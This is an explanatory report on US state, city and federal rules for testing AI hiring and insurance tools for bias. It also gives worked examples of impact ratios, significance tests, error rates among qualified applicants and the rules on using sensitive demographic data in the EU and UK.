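The collective action relies on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, while the Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the age law in 2005, but employers can defend against them more easily than under Title VII, by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

*Mobley* gives the CV-ranking tool's maker its own reason to test the tool for bias, even though no federal rule requires it to. An employer that stops testing because the EEOC has stopped investigating also takes a risk, because applicants who sue can demand its hiring records, and it may have no validation study to defend the tool.

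## Following US state and city rules

No federal law requires the New York employer to test its CV-ranking tool, but New York City requires a yearly audit. If the employer also recruits in Denver, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, it must follow four other sets of rules, none of which requires that audit.

### New York City's yearly audit

Under Local Law 144, an employer can't use a covered tool if the last bias audit is more than a year old. The law applies when the job is based at an office in the city, even part-time. The city's implementing rules, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), specify what the auditor has to compare:

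- men and women
- racial and ethnic groups
- combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women and white men

The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, although Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns both.

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that it selects. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The second method could miss a problem with the CV tool, because men and women might be equally likely to score above the median even if very few women reach the top 50 that the recruiter opens. A careful auditor would also calculate the share of each group that reaches the top 50.

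The audit must normally use data on real applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Those companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). A pooled audit could therefore fail to show that the tool disadvantages women at one of the companies.

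Auditors aren't allowed to guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, for example from their names. They leave out people whose group is unknown, and the employer publishes the number left out. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, but the city doesn't define "statistically significant" or set standards for test data.

The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor can arrange one audit for all its customers, but each employer is responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

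The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and their rates and impact ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The law has no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool after a bad result. One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in that example, though the data include only 12 of them.

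### Colorado's rules for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms, predictive models or outside data such as shopping habits. Life insurers since 2023, and car and health insurers since October 2025, have had to document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it.

In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft of a more precise test for life insurers. Each insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after adjusting for factors such as age and the type of policy. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, it would have to run further tests to find which data was responsible. For example, an insurer that approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of comparable Black applicants would have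 to run these tests if the difference was statistically significant.

The draft relies on estimates of applicants' race, a kind of guesswork that New York City prohibits. Insurers rarely ask applicants about race, so without estimates they might have no data to test. But the estimates are often wrong for individuals, which can hide a real gap between racial groups.

### California's assessments and evidence rules

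California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to write a risk assessment before they use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions such as hiring. The business must describe the benefits, the possible harms (including discrimination) and its safeguards. Businesses that were already using this technology before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to write the assessment. The regulations don't prescribe a bias test.

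However, the rules give some employers a strong reason to run an evaluation. From 1 January 2027, people will be able to opt out of covered automated decision-making technology, with some exceptions. An employer can refuse an applicant's opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without discriminating unlawfully. Such a refusal would be hard to defend without test results. An employer can avoid this problem by letting applicants appeal to a person who can change the decision.

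Under California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that never tested may therefore be in a weaker position than one that found a problem and fixed it. This gives employers less reason to avoid testing for fear of creating evidence, though a report showing bias is still likely to hurt the case of an employer that ignored it.

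### Illinois and Texas

Since January 2026, Illinois's HB 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law also bars them from using ZIP codes as a substitute for protected characteristics, and requires them to tell applicants and employees when they use AI for these decisions. It doesn't require an audit, but an employer whose tool favours applicants with short commutes would be wise to check whether it is in effect selecting by race.

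Under an older Illinois law, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person must collect and report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they invite and reject. The state uses these reports to look for racial bias.

The Texas AI law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results aren't enough to prove intent. A company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence, but this is of limited use for discrimination because statistical tests rarely show what anyone intended.

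The same CV tool could therefore break the law in Chicago because its results are discriminatory, while in Houston the state's AI law would require proof of intent to discriminate. Federal discrimination law also applies to employers in both cities.

Some newer state laws require disclosure but not testing. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers that give official notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

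| Law | What it requires | Consequence of a bad test result | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit | Employer must publish it but can keep using the tool | In force |
| Colorado insurance rules | Documented testing by insurers | Insurer must address unfair discrimination | In force for life, car and health insurance; detailed life-insurance test published as a draft |
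| California privacy regulations | Written risk assessment | No set threshold; may make it harder to refuse opt-outs | In force; existing uses need an assessment by the end of 2027 |
| California employment regulations | No test, but testing counts as evidence | Court can consider the employer's response | In force |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No test; notice of AI use | Possible evidence of a violation | In force |
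| Texas AI law | No test | Unequal results alone don't prove a violation | In force |
| Colorado ADMT law | No test; notices, explanations and human review | Developer must disclose known risks | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |

### How Colorado dropped its general testing duty

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, came closer than any of these laws to a general duty to evaluate high-risk AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026) describes the main duties:

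- Deployers would have needed a risk-management programme, and an impact assessment when they started using a system and every year afterwards.
- Developers would have had to give deployers information about training data and known discrimination risks.
- Developers would also have had to report newly discovered discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days.

An impact assessment would have had to describe the metrics the deployer used to evaluate the system's performance. The Act set no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, but a deployer would have had to look for discrimination risks every year.

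According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Polis objected to the Act's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it and later set up a working group to revise it. Technology companies complained about the cost and the effect on innovation. In August 2025, legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the Act unlawfully required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, while exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity.

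The argument about the exemption seems stronger. The exemption expressly allowed some uses of AI that favour particular groups, whereas a company can often reduce disparate impact without treating anyone differently by race, for example by removing a criterion that has nothing to do with the job. If a court also accepted the broader argument, it could threaten the Illinois law, which prohibits discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination.

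Before the court ruled, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking it to pause the case. He said he didn't intend to enforce the Act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who wanted the protections to take effect and warned that the delay could harm people in Colorado.

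Days later, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law against violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order protects companies from penalties and investigations for this period. The order also covers the law that replaced SB 24-205.

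Legislators passed that replacement, SB 26-189, by large bipartisan majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many industries and doesn't let individuals sue.

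Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require the employer in Denver to tell applicants that it uses the CV tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain the tool's role and how to find out more. Applicants can ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If many of the 450 applicants whose CVs nobody opened requested a review, the employer could argue that it didn't have to review them all.

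The firm that makes the tool must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, the types of data used to train it, and its known limitations and risks. The firm doesn't have to look for limitations or risks, so one that never compares men's scores with women's will have less to disclose than a more careful competitor.

The new law still gives developers and deployers a reason to test for problems early. In a discrimination case under state law, a court must decide how much of the fault lies with each. If the deployer uses the tool as the developer intended, neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

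The new law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and most health-care organisations, except in their role as employers. Insurers subject to the 2021 insurance law count as complying with the new law in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff.

Colorado's privacy law still requires assessments for some automated profiling, but not for profiling of job applicants. Businesses that use profiling for certain important decisions must disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

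Supporters of SB 26-189 reasonably complained about cost. Under the old Act, many employers using the same tool could each have had to write an assessment every year, often without being able to inspect the software. Legislators could have reduced this burden by having the developer test the tool once and share the results, but they dropped the general duty altogether. Like the UK's safeguards for automated decisions, notices help people challenge individual decisions but don't reveal patterns of discrimination.

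### Colorado's unfinished rules

Weiser has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules explaining the required notices and human review. He published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The draft keeps the January start date, though his office says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asks for more certainty, arguing that a promise of leniency doesn't bind the attorney general (Crenshaw, 2026). It wants at least 12 months between the final rules and when the duties they create take effect. It also wants the attorney general to narrow the test for when a tool "materially influences" a decision. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

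The lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file its next request for an injunction by 11 June, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement to wait until Weiser had finished the rules. In October, Mills reported that enforcement was still suspended. If the court's order is still in place in January, companies will have duties under the new law, but the only official who can enforce them won't be able to act. Companies should still prepare, because other discrimination law still applies and the court could rule soon after the rules are final.

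### The dispute over preemption

The Colorado case is part of the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. In the December 2025 executive order that created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, President Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order singled out.

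The order can't override state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court to block a state's law. In Colorado it relied on the Constitution's equal-protection clause. A victory on that ground would invalidate the provisions it challenged, but it wouldn't establish that federal law preempts state AI laws in general. Congress could preempt them by statute, and its members have proposed several versions.

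In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use or deployment of AI would stay in effect.

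Local Law 144 should remain in force under that wording because it regulates employers that use a tool, and so should the Illinois employment law. Colorado's documentation duties are harder to classify because they apply to developers but concern the sale and use of their products. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would move state rules on the safety of frontier models to the federal level.

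Supporters of the draft argue that Congress can set and enforce standards for model development better than individual states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. Some other AI safety groups feared that the draft would override more laws than its wording suggests. The case for a single standard is stronger for developing models than for using them, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, while an employer in New York can audit its own hiring.

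*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different bill, which senators discussed in September. The proposal, by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators hadn't published a text, so it wasn't clear whether this would include laws on hiring or insurance.

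| Measure | Would it reach state laws on the use of AI? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | Yes, through lawsuits and funding conditions | In force for federal agencies; doesn't itself override state law |
| FTC policy statement | Possibly | Proposed |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | No; it targets laws on model development | House discussion draft |
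| FRONTIER Act | No, under its current wording | House bill; sponsors are revising it |
| Senate AI safety bill | Unclear | Under negotiation in September; no published text |

Congress didn't settle the matter before the November elections. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the leading AI companies to regulate themselves, while Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate legislation, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

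Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that members want stricter AI rules but must get them past a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects different state rules to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible.

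Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a law that preempts state rules will probably need support from both parties. Employers shouldn't delay their 2027 audits and assessments in the hope that such a law will pass.

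## Measuring bias: data, metrics and a worked example

New York City's audit rule is unusual among the laws in force because it specifies how to calculate bias. Under most of the others, the tester decides which groups to compare, how to identify their members, what to calculate and how large a difference matters. Two reasonable testers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

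### Choosing the people to compare

A test of a hiring tool should cover everyone who applied, including the people it rejected. The employer's existing staff are a poor substitute. In *Wards Cove*, a 1989 US case, an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly non-white and its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that these figures weren't enough, because the workers had to show which hiring practice caused the disparity (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). A CV-ranking tool is a single identifiable practice, and its logs record whom it ranked low, so its effect is easier to isolate.

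New York City's combined categories pair two sexes with seven ethnic groups, making 14 groups to compare. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes an example with 2,571 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.98 and no ethnic group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. There are only 17 Native American women in the example, and if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90.

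An auditor can leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must still publish the auditor's reason and the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. The percentage threshold is strange because, in an audit of 100,000 applicants, it would let the auditor leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise result.

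In the city's other example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor would have to include groups with only four members. One such group ties for the highest rate because three of its four members scored above the median. If all four had, its rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer uses the CV-ranking tool for a recruitment drive with 1,500 applicants from two groups. The tool "selects" the applicants it ranks high enough for a recruiter to consider. To test the tool, other recruiters read every CV without seeing the ranking and mark which applicants are qualified.

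| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Applicants selected | 300 | 130 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 270 | 100 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 30 | 30 |

The **selection rate** (people selected ÷ people who applied) is 30% for Group A and 26% for Group B. Group B's **impact ratio**, its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, is 0.26 ÷ 0.30 = 0.87.

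Under the **four-fifths rule** in the US Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disadvantage to one group. Group B's ratio passes, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out exceptions to the rule. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

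A common way to check statistical significance is a z test, which compares the difference in rates with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/number in A + 1/number in B)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, 430 ÷ 1,500 or about 0.287. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.0248 gives a z of about 1.6. DCI Consulting, which advises employers, reports that the US office overseeing federal contractors used a threshold of two standard deviations, or a z of 2. A tool with no real difference between the groups would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. DCI describes this as a 95% probability that the result didn't occur by chance. This is a common mistake, because the test doesn't give the probability that a difference is real.

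Group B's result is therefore not statistically significant, but that depends partly on the number of applicants. With the same selection rates and ten times as many applicants, z would be about 5.1. A large employer can therefore fail a significance test with the same ratio that would let a small employer pass. Small employers can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which the agency later withdrew, called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and noted that courts often rely on statistical significance instead.

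The impact ratio also changes if the tester counts rejections instead of selections. Suppose a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which looks harmless, but the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. When most people receive a favorable decision, a tester should report both ratios.

For tools that give scores, New York City bases the ratio on the **scoring rate**, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 510 people in Group A and 240 in Group B score above the median, the scoring rates are 51% and 48%. The ratio is 0.94, compared with 0.87 when it is based on the 430 people the tool selects.

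### Error rates among qualified applicants

The selection rate counts every applicant, whether or not they could do the job. Two other metrics use the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 270 ÷ 500 = 54% | 100 ÷ 250 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 30 ÷ 500 = 6% | 30 ÷ 250 = 12% |

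The selection rate for qualified applicants is 54% in Group A and 40% in Group B. This gap has a z-score of about 3.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of Group B's rate to Group A's is 0.74, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the rule applied only to qualified applicants.

The selection rates do not show this because the tool makes two kinds of error that partly cancel out. If it treated Group B as it treats Group A, it would select 135 of the 250 qualified applicants and 15 of the 250 unqualified ones. It actually selects 35 fewer qualified applicants and 15 more unqualified ones, so the total is only 20 lower, at 130 instead of 150, and the impact ratio depends only on the total.

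A tool can produce this pattern of errors when it has been trained mostly on Group A's CVs. Its training data may include few examples of the universities or job titles common in Group B, so its scores for that group are less reliable. The employer also loses good candidates, so it has its own reason to fix the problem.

Metrics can also disagree when a tool is accurate but has a low impact ratio. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, a tool that selects all the qualified people and nobody else has an impact ratio of 0.6. One respondent in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit using only impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups.

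The objection is correct, but calculating a true-positive rate requires someone to decide which applicants were qualified. Reading 1,500 CVs is expensive, and job performance can't replace that judgment because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

The recruiters who mark the CVs can be biased too. Suppose the tool rejected 150 qualified people in Group B, and the recruiters wrongly mark 50 of them as unqualified. The group's measured true-positive rate would rise from 40% (100 of 250) to 50% (100 of 200). Most of the gap would disappear from the results because the recruiters had made the same mistake as the tool. Removing names from the CVs and having two people mark each one reduces this risk, though it won't help if both recruiters undervalue the same universities.

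A tester with enough resources should calculate both kinds of metric and decide before testing which differences to investigate. Making 20 unrelated comparisons at the 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm on average, even if the tool treats everyone equally. A tester who chooses the metric after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the tool look good.

### Which law would notice

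The table applies the main employment rules to the example.

| Law | What the tester or court would look at | Would it reveal the gap among qualified applicants? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Impact ratio based on selection or scoring rates | No | In force |
| Title VII, using the Uniform Guidelines | Four-fifths rule and statistical significance | Only if someone compares qualified applicants separately | In force; the EEOC plans to rescind its guidelines |
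| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Examination for bias and appropriate accuracy; the provider chooses the metrics | Probably, if the provider measures accuracy for each group | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU equality directives and Equality Act 2010 | Whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and whether the employer can justify it | Yes, if the claimant can obtain the figures | In force |

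In New York, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.87 or 0.94. A rejected applicant suing under Title VII would struggle to build a case on either figure. But if the applicant's lawyers obtained the recruiters' marks, they could argue that the fair comparison is among people who could do the job.

The tool classifies 740 of Group A's 1,000 applicants correctly (74%) but only 320 of Group B's 500 (64%). The group accuracy figures in the AI Act's technical file should show this gap, but they wouldn't show that most of the mistakes are rejections of qualified people.

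### Missing answers, guesses and invented applicants

These calculations need each applicant's group, and many applicants don't give it. In New York City's larger example, the tool assessed another 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown, about 9% of the total.

Even a smaller number of applicants who don't state their group can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose 100 more people apply for the jobs in the worked example without stating their group, and the tool selects 10 of them. If the 10 selected all belong to Group A and the 90 rejected all belong to Group B, the true impact ratio is 0.72. If the groups are reversed, the ratio is almost exactly 1. These are extreme cases, but a tester can calculate them in minutes, and an audit that reports 0.87 without them suggests more certainty than the data support.

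Some testers estimate missing ethnicity data from names and addresses. Random errors in these estimates usually make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose the estimates put 100 people from Group A in Group B and 100 from Group B in Group A, and these errors are unrelated to qualifications or selection. The impact ratio rises from 0.87 to about 0.91, and the gap in true-positive rates shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 10.

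Mistakes in predicting ethnicity aren't random. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, studied a common US method that combines surnames with neighbourhood data. The method was most likely to misclassify people from ethnic minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. If those people are also more likely to get a loan, misclassifying them makes the minority group's approval rate look lower than it is.

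*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) found in mortgage data that assigning each person to a group once the estimated probability passed a threshold generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. Using the probabilities as weights tended to understate it. An insurer running a test like the one in Colorado's draft could therefore find a gap of six points with the first method and four with the second, and only the first would exceed the five-point trigger.

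New York City bans estimates of applicants' missing demographic data but allows test data where real data is too scarce. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) gives the example of an employer that doesn't collect demographic data. An employer that never asks applicants about ethnicity can therefore use invented applicants, but even an employer with thousands of real applications can't estimate the details missing from them. The rule avoids estimation errors but gives employers little reason to start collecting demographic data.

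For some questions, testers can use invented applicants, for example by changing only the name on a real CV and seeing whether the score changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using more than 500 CVs and three language models. The models significantly favoured names common among white people in 85% of tests, and women's names in only 11%. Because nothing else on the CV had changed, the names must have caused the difference.

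The same test wouldn't catch a tool that marks people down for career breaks, which are more common among women, because both versions of the CV have the same career history. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) found that adding privacy protection to synthetic (computer-generated) data changed the relative size of minority groups, and that models trained on the data lost more accuracy for those groups. Synthetic data can show how a tool reacts to a particular change, but an impact ratio calculated from it depends on how realistic the invented applicants are.

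### Access to sensitive data

Asking people is the most reliable way to learn their ethnicity, but the law restricts how an organisation can use the answers. In the EU and the UK, sex and age are ordinary personal data, while ethnicity, health and sexual orientation are special category data, which is subject to stricter rules. Inferring ethnicity from a name may not avoid those rules.

In the EU, Article 4a of the amended AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use special category data to detect and correct bias, to the extent strictly necessary. It replaces a similar provision in Article 10(5). The European Union attached six conditions:

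- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
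- The provider's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The fourth condition makes the CV tool harder to test because the employer may know applicants' ethnicity while the firm has the model, and neither can simply send special category data to the other. The firm could give the employer the scores and a program that calculates the rates. The employer would then return only totals for each group, provided that the groups are large enough to hide individuals. The deletion rule makes it harder for an authority to repeat a test later, so the provider should keep the totals, the code and a signed record of the method.

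Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers, and to providers of systems that aren't high-risk, under the same conditions. The preamble explains that deployers can cause bias too, and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. But the paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so the Paris employer may test the CV tool using ethnicity data but doesn't have to. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare for their own duties.

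Even when a provider is allowed to use data, the data it needs may not exist. French employers rarely record ethnicity, and the country's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity can't be based on ethnic origin or race. A provider that wants to compare ethnic groups in France may have to recruit volunteers or rely on tests from other countries, where applicants' CVs may be quite different.

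The UK makes this easier. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation when necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. The organisation doesn't need each person's consent, though it normally needs a written policy on how it protects the data. It can't use this condition to make decisions about particular people or where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. If a person objects in writing, it must stop using their data within a reasonable time.

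A London employer can therefore ask applicants about ethnicity on a separate form and compare how the tool ranks each group. It can repeat the comparison every year without first showing that synthetic data would not work, although the monitoring must still be necessary. It cannot use the form to raise an individual applicant's score. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* mentions using AI to remove details such as location or ethnic background from CVs. This may help, but a school or job title can reveal the same information, and only a test with group data would show whether the bias has gone.

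In the US, private employers commonly invite applicants to state their race and sex, and under the Uniform Guidelines they should keep records that show a selection method's impact. In June 2026 the White House extended approval for this data collection, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Applicants can decline to answer, and employers keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

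The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the rescission was projected to become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. It wouldn't change how other agencies apply the Guidelines, but it would end the EEOC's support for the four-fifths rule and could lead employers to collect less data.

A separate requirement, the EEO-1 report, covers existing employees. Since 1966, larger employers have had to report their workers' race and sex each year. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end this requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). When it proposed the change in July, the EEOC (2026) argued that collecting the data without any allegation of discrimination might be unconstitutional and could encourage employers to discriminate against people who aren't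 in a minority. The EEOC can still demand records when it investigates a particular employer. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, replied that discrimination will be harder to prove without the data.

Kotagal's argument is stronger for finding suspicious employers than for testing software, because a report on existing staff doesn't cover the applicants a tool rejected. But the vote creates a technical problem in New York City, where the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines the groups in a bias audit as those that employers must report on the EEO-1. Once that duty ends, the city would be wise to write the categories into its own rule. Until it does, auditors should keep using the existing ones, because nothing suggests that the city meant its audit to depend on a federal form.

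### Whether ratios suit European law

EU equality law has no four-fifths rule, which makes it harder for a company that sells software in several countries to use the impact ratio as its single bias test. In each indirect discrimination case, courts decide whether a practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

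The *Seymour-Smith* case shows how far a legal test for indirect discrimination can differ from a fixed ratio. Two women challenged a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would have passed the four-fifths rule. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice thought that this difference alone didn't appear large enough to indicate discrimination, but said that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords then decided by a majority that the persistent gap did need justifying, and that the government had justified it.

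*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) builds on cases like this to argue that software can't settle whether discrimination is unlawful, because judges choose the comparison, the threshold and the weight of the justification to fit the facts of each case. It proposes that developers instead give courts consistent statistics. Its preferred measure takes applicants who are alike in some relevant respect and compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted.

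In the worked example, Group B makes up 39% of the qualified applicants whom the tool rejected but only 27% of those it selected. This points to the problem that the impact ratio did not show. The tester should report qualified and unqualified applicants separately, because the difference is reversed among the unqualified and averaging the two would hide it. Someone also has to decide which characteristics count as relevant. If the employer compares only applicants with the same years of experience, it may remove the effect of career breaks from the figures, even when a woman wants to challenge the weight given to unbroken experience.

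There are good reasons to use a fixed ratio, 0.8 or stricter, as a trigger for further investigation, which is close to how the US guidelines work on paper. Companies need to know when to act. A provider can't ask a judge about every update, and without a number it may treat any result as acceptable. A common ratio also lets customers compare products. But these reasons don't justify using the ratio as a pass mark in Europe, because a provider whose tool scores 0.87 still needs to know whether the tool overlooks qualified people in one group.

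## Measuring performance: accuracy, thresholds and change after release

A bias metric compares rates between groups, so it is only as reliable as the performance test that produced those rates. The law gives little guidance on designing that test. From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and someone has to turn that phrase into a pass-or-fail test.

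### Writing the test plan

A hospital buying software to spot lung cancer should begin its plan by stating how it will use the results. If the software only sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, missing a cancer delays the reading by a few days. If the hospital files unflagged scans without anyone reading them, the same mistake could be fatal.

A general ranking of products can't replace this step. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) describes US government tests of software that estimates people's ages from their faces. The algorithms' ranking changed with the people's demographics, the image resolution and the age limit.

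The next choice is the metric. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the disease whom the software finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. The software gives each scan a score and flags those above a **score threshold**. Lowering that threshold finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer and the hospital is considering two settings:

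| Score threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Lower | 95 | 5 | 1,188 |

The lower threshold finds five more cancers and causes 693 more false alarms, or about 139 for each extra cancer. The plan should state how many false alarms the hospital would accept to find one more cancer. Otherwise an engineer may make this medical decision without realising it.

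A single error rate is never enough to judge how well a system performs. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial of live facial recognition (LFR), with only one false match. A system that never raised an alert would have had no false matches, so this figure doesn't show whether the technology can find the people police are looking for. The trial also produced no arrests directly from the technology.

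The developer should fix the score threshold using one set of scans and write down the **pass mark**, the performance the software must reach. It should do both before running the software on scans it has never used, from hospitals with similar scanners and patients.

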